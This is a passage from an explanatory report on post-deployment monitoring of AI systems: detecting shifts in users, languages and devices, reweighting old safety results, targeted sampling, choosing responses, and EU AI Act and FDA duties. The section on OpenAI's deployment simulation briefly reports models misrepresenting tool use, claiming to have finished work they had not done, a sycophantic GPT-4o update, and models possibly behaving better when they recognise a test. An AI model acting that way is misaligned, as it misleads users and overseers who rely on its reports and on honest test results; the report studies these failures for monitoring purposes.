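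A long good record can hide a sudden deterioration. If the failure rate is 0.8% for a year and then jumps to 3%, the average since launch takes more than five weeks to reach even 1%. To react faster, the team can start a new test every week and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. If this continues indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur, but if each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks.

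### When few answers have been checked

The method also requires someone to determine which replies failed, which is slow and expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by having another model judge most replies. For example, the judge might mark 1.4% of 20,000 replies as failures. In a separate random sample of 1,000 replies, people find failures in 1.8% and the judge in 1.3%. The team adds the 0.5-point difference to the judge's 1.4% and estimates a failure rate of 1.9%. Because people check a new sample each time, the judge's error rates don't have to stay constant.

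In a test of a small question-answering model, the researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, while a method that used only correct labels raised it at step 530. Each step provided one correct label, so with the judge the team needed about 30 fewer. A more accurate judge reduced the number further. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a team that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

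Some methods don't require correct labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check. The second model may also be least reliable where the team most needs it, such as in a language missing from its training data.

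Medicine has the same shortage of labels. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a two-stage procedure. The hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance or below a fixed minimum. Each test has a stated false-alarm rate and a stated chance of detecting a real change. Hospitals now often monitor informally and sporadically, and Dolin and colleagues argue that formal tests would give regulators reproducible evidence.

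Checking the patients' data first reduces the need for labels, because a hospital can compare ages and blood pressures without knowing the final diagnoses. But a harmful change is caught only if both stages detect it. If each stage independently detects 80% of such changes, the two together catch 64%. A change in medical guidance may leave the patients' data unchanged, so detecting it requires a test that uses correct labels from the start.

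Performance tests need many labels too. A hospital needs the true outcomes of about 540 patients from each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it sees 60 suitable patients a month and learns each outcome after 90 days, collecting the new data takes a year.

Dolin and colleagues suggest using earlier outcomes as substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. This would shorten the year-long delay by only two months, because most of it comes from waiting for enough patients. Substitutes can become unreliable over time, so the hospital has to monitor them too. Dolin and colleagues also suggest labeling the most informative cases and using tests designed for cases selected this way.

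Some outcomes remain unknown. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody learns whether the warning was right. A chatbot's developer seldom hears what happened to a person who asked about chest pain. In both cases, experts can judge whether the output was reasonable given what was known at the time, but the resulting error rate measures how often they disagreed with the system, not how often it harmed patients.

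Dolin and colleagues restrict their proposal to models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and exclude language models. They also assume that cases within each period are independent, which would not be true during a flu outbreak. A test of average performance can also miss a decline in one group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), for instance, a classifier's accuracy dropped 1.3% overall but more than 5% in a subgroup.

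### Seasons, slow drift and the choice of a baseline

Every test compares new data with older data, called the baseline. Suppose questions about fever make up 6% of the health assistant's conversations in July and 12% in January. A team that uses July as its baseline will get an alarm every winter. Comparing January with the previous January removes that alarm, and comparing whole weeks avoids similar alarms at weekends.

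But an expected change can still be harmful. If the assistant fails in 5% of conversations about fever and 0.5% of the rest, R is 0.77% in July and 1.04% in January. The safety claim fails every winter, and a team that compares each winter only with the last one will never notice. It needs last January's data to detect unusual changes and the original test data to check whether the safety claim still holds.

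Slow drift is hard to see when the baseline is recent. Suppose the share of conversations in other languages starts at 20% and rises by 0.3 points a week, and the team labels 10,000 conversations each week. The difference between two consecutive weeks has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so each weekly rise looks like noise. After a year the share is 35.6% and R has passed 1%. If the team had compared each week with the original 20%, the rise would have reached about six standard errors after eight weeks.

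Some monitoring methods replace the baseline after every alarm so that they can detect the next change. *What Changed?* (2026) describes one such method and warns that its false-alarm guarantee covers only the time between two resets. Resetting can also hide a gradual change that matters to a safety claim. If a figure rises from 20% to 35% in five steps of three points, a team could investigate each step and accept it as small without ever comparing 35% with the original 20%. The team should therefore keep the original baseline for the safety claim, even if its alarms use a newer one.

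The measuring tools can change too. A switch from one language identifier to another can look like an influx of Slovak speakers, and the company behind a judge model can update it without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records which judge it used in every run and compares the scores with baselines over two different windows. The recorded name may not change when the judge does, so a team can also keep 1,000 old replies and have the judge score them again each month. If it marks 40 as failures in March and 55 in April, the team should check for a change in the judge before looking for one in the users.

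## Do the original safety results still apply to the new context?

Once a team knows that its users have changed, it has to decide whether to recalculate its old safety results or run new tests. Recalculating takes almost no effort and works well when only the mix of users has changed, but for other changes it can give a wrong answer without any warning.

### Reweighting and its cost

Reweighting means recalculating an old result by weighting each group by its current share of use, as in the calculation that raised the chatbot's R from 0.8% to 1.325%. The new result is correct only if the failure rate within each group has not changed since testing.

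A reweighted result is also less precise than the original. Suppose the team tested 800 English prompts and 200 in other languages. To represent the new mix, each English prompt has to count 0.5625 times and each of the others 2.75 times. The standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size. If prompt $i$ has weight $a_i$, then

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.5625^2+200\times 2.75^2}\approx 566$$

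So the 1,000 old prompts carry about as much information as 566 new ones chosen at the 45/55 mix.

Even 566 is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in every group, but the non-English prompts fail four times as often and now have most of the weight. Allowing for that, the old test is about as informative as 420 new prompts. The non-English failure rate is also based on only four failures in 200 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.55% and 5%. That uncertainty alone puts R between about 0.5% and 3%, so the old test can't show whether R is below 1%.

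*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, gives a rule of thumb that reweighting is adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the actual one, and possible but unstable between 1% and 10%. The chatbot passes easily with 57%. However, a sample can pass and still be too small to measure rare failures, because the rule only checks whether the old and new groups overlap. A team with 1,000 prompts would pass with an effective sample of 101, which at a failure rate of 1% would contain about one failure.

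The effective sample size also doesn't account for untested groups. If a tenth of conversations are now in Amharic, which the original test didn't include, and the rest keep the 80/20 mix, the old prompts all still have equal weight and the formula still gives 1,000.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and the same 75 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. A team with only the English results could not have found this risk by reweighting them, because the English rate was zero. The exact figures are uncertain because software translated the requests and judged the replies. The highest Yoruba figure, 24% for one type of request, comes from six replies that the software judged unsafe and no Yoruba speaker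 checked.

Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. The calibration was sound for the people it was based on, so reanalyzing the original data could not have revealed the fault.

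### Splitting a rise into its parts

A team can check whether reweighting is enough by comparing the reweighted result with a new measurement. In the earlier example, where use moves to 45/55 and the non-English failure rate rises to 3%, reweighting predicts 1.325% but the true rate is 1.875%. If the team has checked enough conversations to rule out chance, the 0.55-point gap shows that the old failure rates no longer apply.

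As explained earlier, the split of the whole 1.075-point rise depends on whether the team uses old or new shares as weights. The choice moves 0.35 points from one cause to the other, because the additional non-English conversations also fail at the higher rate. Using the average of the old and new values as weights gives half of this to each cause:

$$R'-R=\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,\frac{r_g+r'_g}{2}+\sum_g (r'_g-r_g)\,\frac{w_g+w'_g}{2}$$

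The mix then accounts for 0.70 points and the failure rate for 0.375.

If the team also changed the model and the phones, there are more ways to divide the rise among the changes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. With two changes, this method gives the same 0.70 and 0.375.

No formula can give an old failure rate for a group that wasn't there before. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares old and new error rates only on the kinds of input that both periods share, and attributes the rest of the change in error rate to the different mix of inputs. For the chatbot, that would mean comparing old and new error rates in English and reporting Amharic separately.

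*Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method for finding groups whose decline the average hides. The method tests whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance for any group above a minimum size, then looks for the variables that could explain the drop. Experts choose the size and the tolerance in advance so that the test doesn't raise alarms about trivial changes.

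The team can do all of this only if it recorded its groups at the time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift in reviewers' scores for an AI agent used in interviews. A software release in April might have taken several batches of interviews to show its full effect, someone might have changed the live system without recording it, or the interviewees might have changed. The change log wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right.

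### How many conversations a small group needs

In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, a language used in 0.1% of conversations would appear in about ten. If the chatbot failed in 6% of that language's conversations, the team would have a 54% chance of finding no failures in those ten.

As in the connection tests, 300 independent trials without a failure still allow a rate near 1%. (In general, the limit is about $3/n$ for $n$ trials.) Detecting a change takes many more. For an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each sample needs about

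$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations. Telling 1% from 2% takes roughly 2,300 from before the change and 2,300 from after it. For the language with a 0.1% share, a random sample would have to contain 2.3 million conversations to include that many. Telling 1% from 5% takes only about 280 in each period, so in small groups it's more realistic to look for large deteriorations.

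The team can avoid these huge samples by oversampling small groups, which means checking more of their conversations than their share would call for. For example, it might check 300 random Amharic conversations, then weight the result by Amharic's true share when calculating R.

The selection within the group still has to be random, so complaints are not a substitute, however many there are. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated non-random selection using conversations whose users had rated every reply. When rejected replies were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, the estimate of satisfaction was wrong. Collecting more data made the calculated margin of error smaller but did not correct the estimate.

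Real feedback can be far more lopsided. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a live system whose quality was 34% based on user ratings, but 83% after correction. Some types of interaction were over-represented in its feedback by a factor of more than 28. Reweighting by type can correct only part of this bias.

### Looking where failures are likely

Teams can also oversample conversations that look risky. Suppose a filter flags 2% of conversations, and 40% of those are failures, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate, R, is then about 0.9%. If the team checks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, about 20% of its sample will be failures, but weighting each group by its share of all conversations corrects the estimate to 0.9%. The margin of error is half what it would be for 1,000 random conversations.

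*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has measured harmful content this way every day for over a year. Items with many views and high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, but every item has some chance, so the method can find harm that the risk model missed. Pinterest also records each sampled item's views by country, so it can calculate a rate for each country from one sample. A language model labels the items, and its false alarms distort the results most when violations are rare. Labels for rare languages have the same problem.

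Sampling by a poor risk score can make the result less precise. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found that, for a breast-cancer classifier with 50 labels, sampling by risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups first, then sampling by score within each group, did 1.65 times as well as random sampling.

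In theory, groups whose results vary more should get more of the checks. But Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out that a team can't know how much results vary until it has labelled many of them. Guessing may add little work. At the 45/55 mix, the ideal division of 1,000 checks is about 290 in English and 710 in other languages, which would save only about 9% of the work compared with 450 and 550. Dividing checks this way is ideal for R as a whole, but it would give a language with a 0.1% share hardly any, so the team should set a minimum for each group.

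Another option is to borrow information from similar groups. Kawano and colleagues combine each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups, and give the prediction more weight when the group has little data. In one sample, for the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, this narrowed the intervals from 15 points wide to 7 on a 100-point satisfaction scale.

Smoothing could be dangerous for a group that really is different. Suppose 2 of 20 Amharic conversations fail, while failure rates in other languages are typically within about one percentage point of 2%. Simple smoothing toward the other languages' rates would turn the observed 10% into an estimate of about 2.2%. This is sensible if Amharic resembles the other languages, but the team still needs to find out whether it does. Two failures in 20 should lead to more tests, whatever the smoothed estimate.

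### Where new test questions can come from

| Source | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated prompts | Known harms in a new language | Lose slang, euphemisms and local references |
| Prompts written by native speakers | Harms the developer didn't know about | Slow to write, and the writers have to guess what others will ask |
| Sampled conversations | How often known failures happen in current use | Require access to private messages, and miss people who aren't using the system yet |
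| Staged release | Faults that appear only in the live system | Real people receive the bad answers |
| Field study | What people do with the answers | Covers few places and costs a lot |

Translating the original tests is the quickest way to start. Gaikwad's whole experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours. But a translated test can measure the wrong thing. Gaikwad had to discard the prompts about copyright because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting those failures as refusals would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English, when it was only less capable. Gaikwad also cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts, whose creators found that tests centred on English overstate safety in other languages.

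A staged release gives a new version to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old version immediately if quality falls. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, 5% for two days is 100,000 conversations. A language used in 0.1% of conversations would account for 100 of them, and a 2% failure rate would produce only two failures. The team could give the new version to more speakers of that language, but this would expose more of the users it knows least about to any failures.

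Some harms, such as over-reliance on a classroom chatbot, don't appear in any single answer, so detecting them requires observing the same people repeatedly. Many teams may not be able to run studies with large, varied groups in real settings alone, so Schwartz and colleagues call for shared methods and tools.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well tests based on real conversations predict a model's behaviour after release. The researchers take a recent ChatGPT conversation, delete the old model's last reply, have an unreleased model write a new one, and use another model to grade it. They applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying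 about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its release, but the other forecasts were retrospective.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in seven.

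Predicting the actual rates was harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but a few were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

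Assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's users and from its own, so that only the conversations differed. Without the errors caused by an unrealistic test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So over a few months, changes in what people asked caused less forecast error than differences between the test set-up and the live service. This is good evidence that recent conversations remain useful for testing, at least on average.

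The average may not hold for every group. The study left out business customers, companies that build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Rarely used languages would be hard to study even with all this data. A language used in 0.1% of the 1.3 million conversations would appear in about 1,300 of them, too few to expect even one case of a failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000.

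The rates also changed while a model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during this time, which may explain some of the variation. Still, Williams and colleagues suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations, rather than those from a longer period.

Much older conversations were still useful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But they were off by a factor of about 37 for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. WildChat consists mostly of short chats,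 so it contains few situations in which a model could make that claim.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to tell real conversations from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all traditional tests as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional test results would be too optimistic.

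OpenAI says the method can't find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use tests designed to provoke rare but severe harm.

### Combinations of changes

Testing each change separately can miss failures that appear only when two changes are combined. Suppose the server model fails in 0.5% of English conversations and 2.5% of Swahili ones, and the compressed model on a phone fails in 1.5% of English ones. Adding the two increases gives an estimate of 3.5% for Swahili on the phone. But if compression breaks the weakest refusals first, as the research on quantisation suggests it might, the real rate could be 9%. To measure it, the team has to test the compressed model in Swahili.

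The test also has to include some comparisons that change only one factor, or it can't show what caused a difference in results. Gaikwad cites a study that found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English messages. That comparison changes both language and length, so by itself it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Multiplying the shares of separate features can make their combination look rarer than it is. If 0.5% of conversations are in Amharic, 10% are on an old phone and 2% happen offline, multiplying these shares gives 10 conversations per million with all three features. But if half of Amharic conversations are on an old phone, and a fifth of those happen offline, the true number is 500 per million.

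Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Four kinds of user, 12 languages, four connection conditions and six types of phone make 1,152 combinations, and testing each with 300 prompts would take 345,600 prompts. Software engineers reduce the number of combinations with pairwise testing, which uses a smaller set in which every pair of conditions appears at least once. Here, 72 combinations are enough. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) shows that as the number of factors grows, the number of full combinations rises exponentially, but the number of tests needed to cover all pairs or triples rises much more slowly.

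Pairwise testing works for ordinary software because most failures involve only a few factors, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Whether this is also true of language models' safety failures is an open question. The problem with Burmese text on a Zawgyi phone involved two factors, so pairwise testing could have caught it. But a new language on an old phone offline involves three, and the 72 tests would include each pairing of language and phone under only one of the four connection conditions. The team should add tests for any three-factor combination it has particular reason to worry about.

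The team can compare its tests with current use to find which combinations it has missed. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure of the share of combinations in one set of data that are absent from another. If last month's conversations contained 200 pairs of conditions and the tests lacked 30 of them, the result is 0.15. The measure counts a pair that appears in five conversations the same as one that appears in 50,000, so the team should also calculate the share of conversations that include any of the 30 pairs.

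*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a way to give some conditions more weight when testing self-driving cars. Experts weight each class of conditions by importance, and the test data are complete only when the number of examples in each class is at least its weight. A team could similarly require 300 offline prompts about medicine doses and ten offline prompts for small talk.

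### Which groups to test first

An obvious objection is that nobody can afford to keep retesting. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 in fees to run one large benchmark on a single model, and human checks can cost much more. But a team doesn't have to retest every group equally often. It can rank them by how much harm the next tests could uncover, using three things: the group's share of use, how uncertain its failure rate is, and how much harm a failure does. One possible score is

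$$S_g=w_g\times\Delta_g\times h_g$$

where $\Delta_g$ is how far 300 more tests would probably narrow the range of plausible failure rates. The figures below are invented for the health assistant, with the score given per million conversations. The groups can overlap, because the team only ranks the scores and doesn't add them up.

| Group | Share | Plausible failure rate | Narrowing from 300 tests | Harm per failure | Score |
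|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s | 2% | 0% to 10% | 6 points | 10 | 12,000 |
| Amharic speakers | 0.5% | 0% to 30% | 26 points | 1 | 1,300 |
| Dose questions offline on old phones | 0.3% | 1% to 12% | 6 points | 5 | 900 |
| French-speaking adults | 15% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.18 points | 1 | 270 |
| English-speaking adults | 70% | 0.4% to 0.7% | 0.004 points | 1 | 28 |

English speakers are last on the list, even though they have most of the conversations, because the team has already tested 10,000 of their prompts and would learn almost nothing from 300 more. Testing the top three groups takes 900 prompts rather than 345,600. If a software update changed the model, the old English results would no longer be reliable, the plausible range would widen, and English could move to the top of the list.

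Several inputs are judgements, so the team should check whether the order depends on them. Under-18s would stay first even if a failure harmed them only twice as much as it harmed adults. The upper limit of 30% for Amharic is little more than a guess, but halving it would only move Amharic down to third place. Where a different guess would change the order, a quick test of 50 prompts may be more useful than a long argument about the right value.

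The score's one serious flaw is that a small enough group will always rank low. A language with a 0.01% share would score only about 30, however little the team knew about it, but its speakers could still get dangerous answers every day. The team should reserve some of its budget for small groups regardless of their scores. It should also stop testing a group once it knows its failure rate is too high, because the money is then better spent on fixing the problem.

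## Who must act when an assumption fails, and what can they do?

When users in a group are getting too many bad answers, or the team can no longer show that they aren't, the team's options range from investigating to shutting the system down.

| Response | When it fits | Example for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An indicator has crossed its threshold, nobody knows why, and the possible harm is small | Check whether a new language identifier caused a jump in Slovak |
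| Retest | The change is real and the old results don't cover it | Run 300 prompts in Amharic |
| Add a safeguard for one group | The group has failures of a known kind | Show Amharic speakers dose advice that a clinician has approved |
| Limit a feature by language or device | One function fails badly in conditions that software can recognise | Turn off dose questions on phones that run the compressed model |
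| Roll back | The failures began with an update, and the old version does better in current use | Restore last month's model |
| Withdraw | Failures are severe, nothing narrower works, and people have somewhere safer to turn | Close the assistant to under-18s and send them to the nurse helpline |

A team doesn't have to take these steps in order. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a month, 5,000 of them in Amharic, and up to 30% of the Amharic ones could be failing. If testing takes three weeks, up to 1,050 Amharic conversations could fail before the results arrive. Adding approved dose advice takes little effort, so the team should add it before testing and remove it if the results are good.

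Limiting a feature works only as well as the software that decides whom to limit. In the earlier example, a language identifier labeled 18,900 of every million messages as being in a particular language, but only 9,000 of them were. Blocking messages with that label would stop 9,900 messages in other languages and miss 1,000 in the language it was meant to block. Phones report their model names more reliably, but a limit by device mostly affects people who can't afford a better phone.

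A rollback suits a sudden fault in a new version, such as the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, but it can hurt people the update helped. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in English from 0.5% to 0.8% and lowers it in Swahili from 6% to 3%, and a tenth of conversations are in Swahili and the rest in English. Per million conversations, rolling back would prevent 2,700 failures in English and bring back 3,000 in Swahili. If the company can run both versions, it can use the better one for each language, but it then has to test both.

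### The harm of overreacting

The Michigan hospital could turn off its sepsis model because doctors and nurses were still there to look for sepsis, but the health assistant's users may have nobody to turn to. Suppose the assistant fails in 300 of its 5,000 monthly Amharic conversations, or 6%. If the company withdraws it, half of those 5,000 questions might go to a general chatbot that fails in 10% of them, and the other half might go unanswered, with comparable harm in 8% of cases. Withdrawal would then make things worse, with 250 + 200 = 450 bad outcomes a month. If all these people could instead call an Amharic-speaking nurse who gave bad advice 1% of the time, withdrawal would reduce the bad outcomes to 50.

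R can't guide this decision because it counts only the conversations that take place. When other languages are at 30%, the team could cut R from 0.95% to 0.5% by refusing everyone who doesn't write in English. The register should also record how many people the company turns away, though the count will miss those who come back and write in poor English. Refusing these users also means the company loses the Amharic conversations it would need to improve the assistant.

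A company can always excuse neglect by claiming that a poor service is better than none. This claim is convincing only if the company has looked at what people would use instead, tells them how often the assistant fails in their language, and has set a date for fixing the failures.

Constant small corrections can also do damage. Dolin and colleagues warn that a medical model that keeps learning from new data can fit noise and lose accuracy unnoticed, which may widen the gap for under-represented patients. Continual updating also leaves a regulator with no fixed version to examine.

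### Setting thresholds before launch

It's best to agree on thresholds before launch, when nobody yet has users to lose by enforcing them. The starting point is the highest failure rate the company will tolerate. With a 1% ceiling on R and a 0.5% failure rate in English, the largest tolerable share of other languages, $x$, depends on their failure rate, $r$ (in percent):

$$x=\frac{1-0.5}{r-0.5}$$

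At $r$ = 2, this gives the limit of one third. The alarm has to sound before the share reaches that limit, because the team needs time to act. Suppose the share is growing by 0.3 points a week, and testing and fixing the assistant takes eight weeks. The share would grow by 2.4 points in that time. If the team labels 10,000 conversations a week, noise could also lower the measured share by 0.75 points. Subtracting both from 33.3% leaves about 30%, the threshold in the register. If the share were growing by one point a week, the team would have to act at about 25%.

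The limit is very sensitive to $r$, which the team may not know well.

| Failure rate in other languages | Largest share that keeps R at 1% or less |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 5% | 11% |

The 2% came from four failures in 200 prompts, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the limit on other languages' share of use would be 11%, but their share was already 20% at launch. A cautious team would have concluded that it couldn't yet make the safety claim. If it had found 40 failures in 2,000 prompts, the rate could plausibly have been as high as 2.7%, and the limit would have been about 23%, assuming the English rate was exact. More testing before launch therefore lets the team keep making the claim through larger changes in who uses the system.

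The team also has to decide what to presume when there is little evidence. When Dolin and colleagues test a model against a minimum standard, they presume that it meets the standard until the data show otherwise. Suppose the limit on the failure rate for Amharic is 1%, and two of 100 checked conversations fail. If the true rate were 1%, two or more failures would occur by chance about 26% of the time, so the test raises no alarm, although the true rate could also be 6%. If the team instead had to show that the rate was under 1%, it could not do so with the same data. A reasonable compromise is to begin a mild response, such as a safeguard, when the team can't show that the rate is under the limit, and to reserve withdrawal for when it can show that the rate is over the limit.

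### What each party can see

A threshold is useless if the person responsible for it can't see the indicator. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor and how to reduce the burden on users as open questions. Deciding who should monitor is difficult partly because several parties each have some of the facts.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test results for each group, changes to the model | Who its business customers' users are | Retest, fix, roll back, suspend a customer |
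| Deploying organisation | Its patients, pupils or customers, and what they need | How the developer tested the model, or when it changed | Add human checks, limit or stop use |
| App store or cloud host | For a store, countries, phone types and age ratings; for a host, traffic and chips | What people ask, and whether the answers are right | Remove an app, correct an age rating, move traffic to other servers |
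| User | Their own age and language, and what appeared on the screen | Whether other people get the same bad answers | Report a problem, stop using the system |

Responsibility for the talking toys was split among these parties. OpenAI's age limit, the toymakers' advertising and Amazon's age settings contradicted one another, and any of these companies could have noticed by comparing information with another.

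A contract could require the developer to give each business customer a list of the groups it tested, and require the customer to send back monthly totals by age band, language and phone type. The developer would then know when a customer had moved outside the tested context, without reading any conversations. Users can also report problems, but they are poor monitors. For example, a parent who asks about a fever usually can't tell whether the dose in the answer is right.

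### Models with downloadable weights

The maker of a model whose weights anyone can download often gets no such totals. A company might download the weights, compress the model, train it further on its own data and put it in an app. Questions and answers then pass between the app's users and the company's servers, or never leave the phone. The maker can count downloads, but one download can serve a million people, and a thousand others may come from students trying the model out. The maker therefore doesn't know $w_g$. Once the company has compressed the model and trained it further, the maker no longer knows $r_g$ either.

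A maker that releases its model's weights can't put a reporting tool in them, because they are only numbers, and other people control the software that runs them. The maker can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If it also runs its own service, as Moonshot AI does, it can study the people who use that service, but they may differ from those who use copies run by others.

EU lawmakers recognised this difference when they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track misuse. It also says that which corrections are reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source. That passage covers only the ban, but the same practical limits apply to monitoring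 languages and phones.

The maker can still publish the model's failure rates for each language and level of compression, along with tests that others can run. Whoever deploys the model then has to do most of the work a developer would otherwise do. A large hospital may manage that, but a three-person company probably won't without help.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main monitoring duties on the providers (developers) and deployers of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as education, employment and biometrics. An ordinary chatbot is usually in neither category.

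The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to "other devices and software". The article mainly requires providers to check performance, and doesn't explicitly require them to compare current users, languages, connections or devices with those in their tests.

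The duties that the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers come closer to a check of the context. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. A bank that feeds loan applications into a model could do this, but a company with a chatbot has little control over what people type. Deployers also have to judge the data against the intended purpose, which may be much broader than what the provider tested.

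Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could require them to monitor its assumptions by including its assumption register in those instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 includes no milder step, such as a safeguard for one group. Deployers must also report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for comparing the same month in two different years.

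Under the 2026 amendment, these deployer duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

It is less clear whether Article 72 applies yet. It belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not move. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, treats monitoring and incident reporting as applicable to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. Even if Article 72 already applies, it can't achieve much until those later dates, when the requirements that providers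 must judge their systems against start to apply.

The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A change in how a system is used, or by whom, therefore does not trigger the duties. For example, if a company launched a tutoring system for English-speaking adults in November 2027 and found two years later that most of its users were Amharic-speaking teenagers, that alone would not bring the system under the rules.

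The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include each group's expected share of use and a limit on how much that share may change. Using the template will be voluntary, because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose one.

### Medical devices and vehicles

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the context mainly before launch. An FDA official told a conference that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it on such patients, MedTech Dive reported. After launch, much of the agency's attention goes to software changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new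 application as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

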